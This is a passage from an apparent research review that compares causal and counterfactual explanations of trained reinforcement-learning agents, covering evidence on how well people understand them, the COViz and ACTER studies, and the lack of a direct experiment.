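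The type of variable may matter too. Participants got better with practice at judging the alcohol cases that depended on a person's sex or a full stomach, but not those that depended on weight, units of alcohol or drinking time, whichever explanation they received. An agent's state consists largely of numbers, such as speeds, distances and battery levels, so people may learn less about it from either kind of explanation.

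People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to their understanding. This is the result most likely to apply to agents, because studies of agents have also found it.

A direct test would give some people causal chains for a trained agent and others counterfactuals for the same agent, then measure how well each group understood the agent. Searches of arXiv and PubMed turned up no such experiment, but they were limited to looking up the studies discussed here by name, so one may exist.

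Comparing counterfactual explanations directly with causal ones is difficult in practice because causal methods typically need a causal graph. Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward bars instead, partly because they could not have applied a causal method to their driving agents without first drawing or learning a graph of the traffic.

The *ACTER* study is the closest existing experiment on a trained agent. One group learned which action was responsible for a crash, which is a simple causal claim, and another group received the same claim plus a counterfactual. The counterfactual made people more confident but not more accurate. However, ACTER identified the responsible action by searching for changes that would have prevented the crash, so both explanations came from a counterfactual method, and neither included a causal chain.
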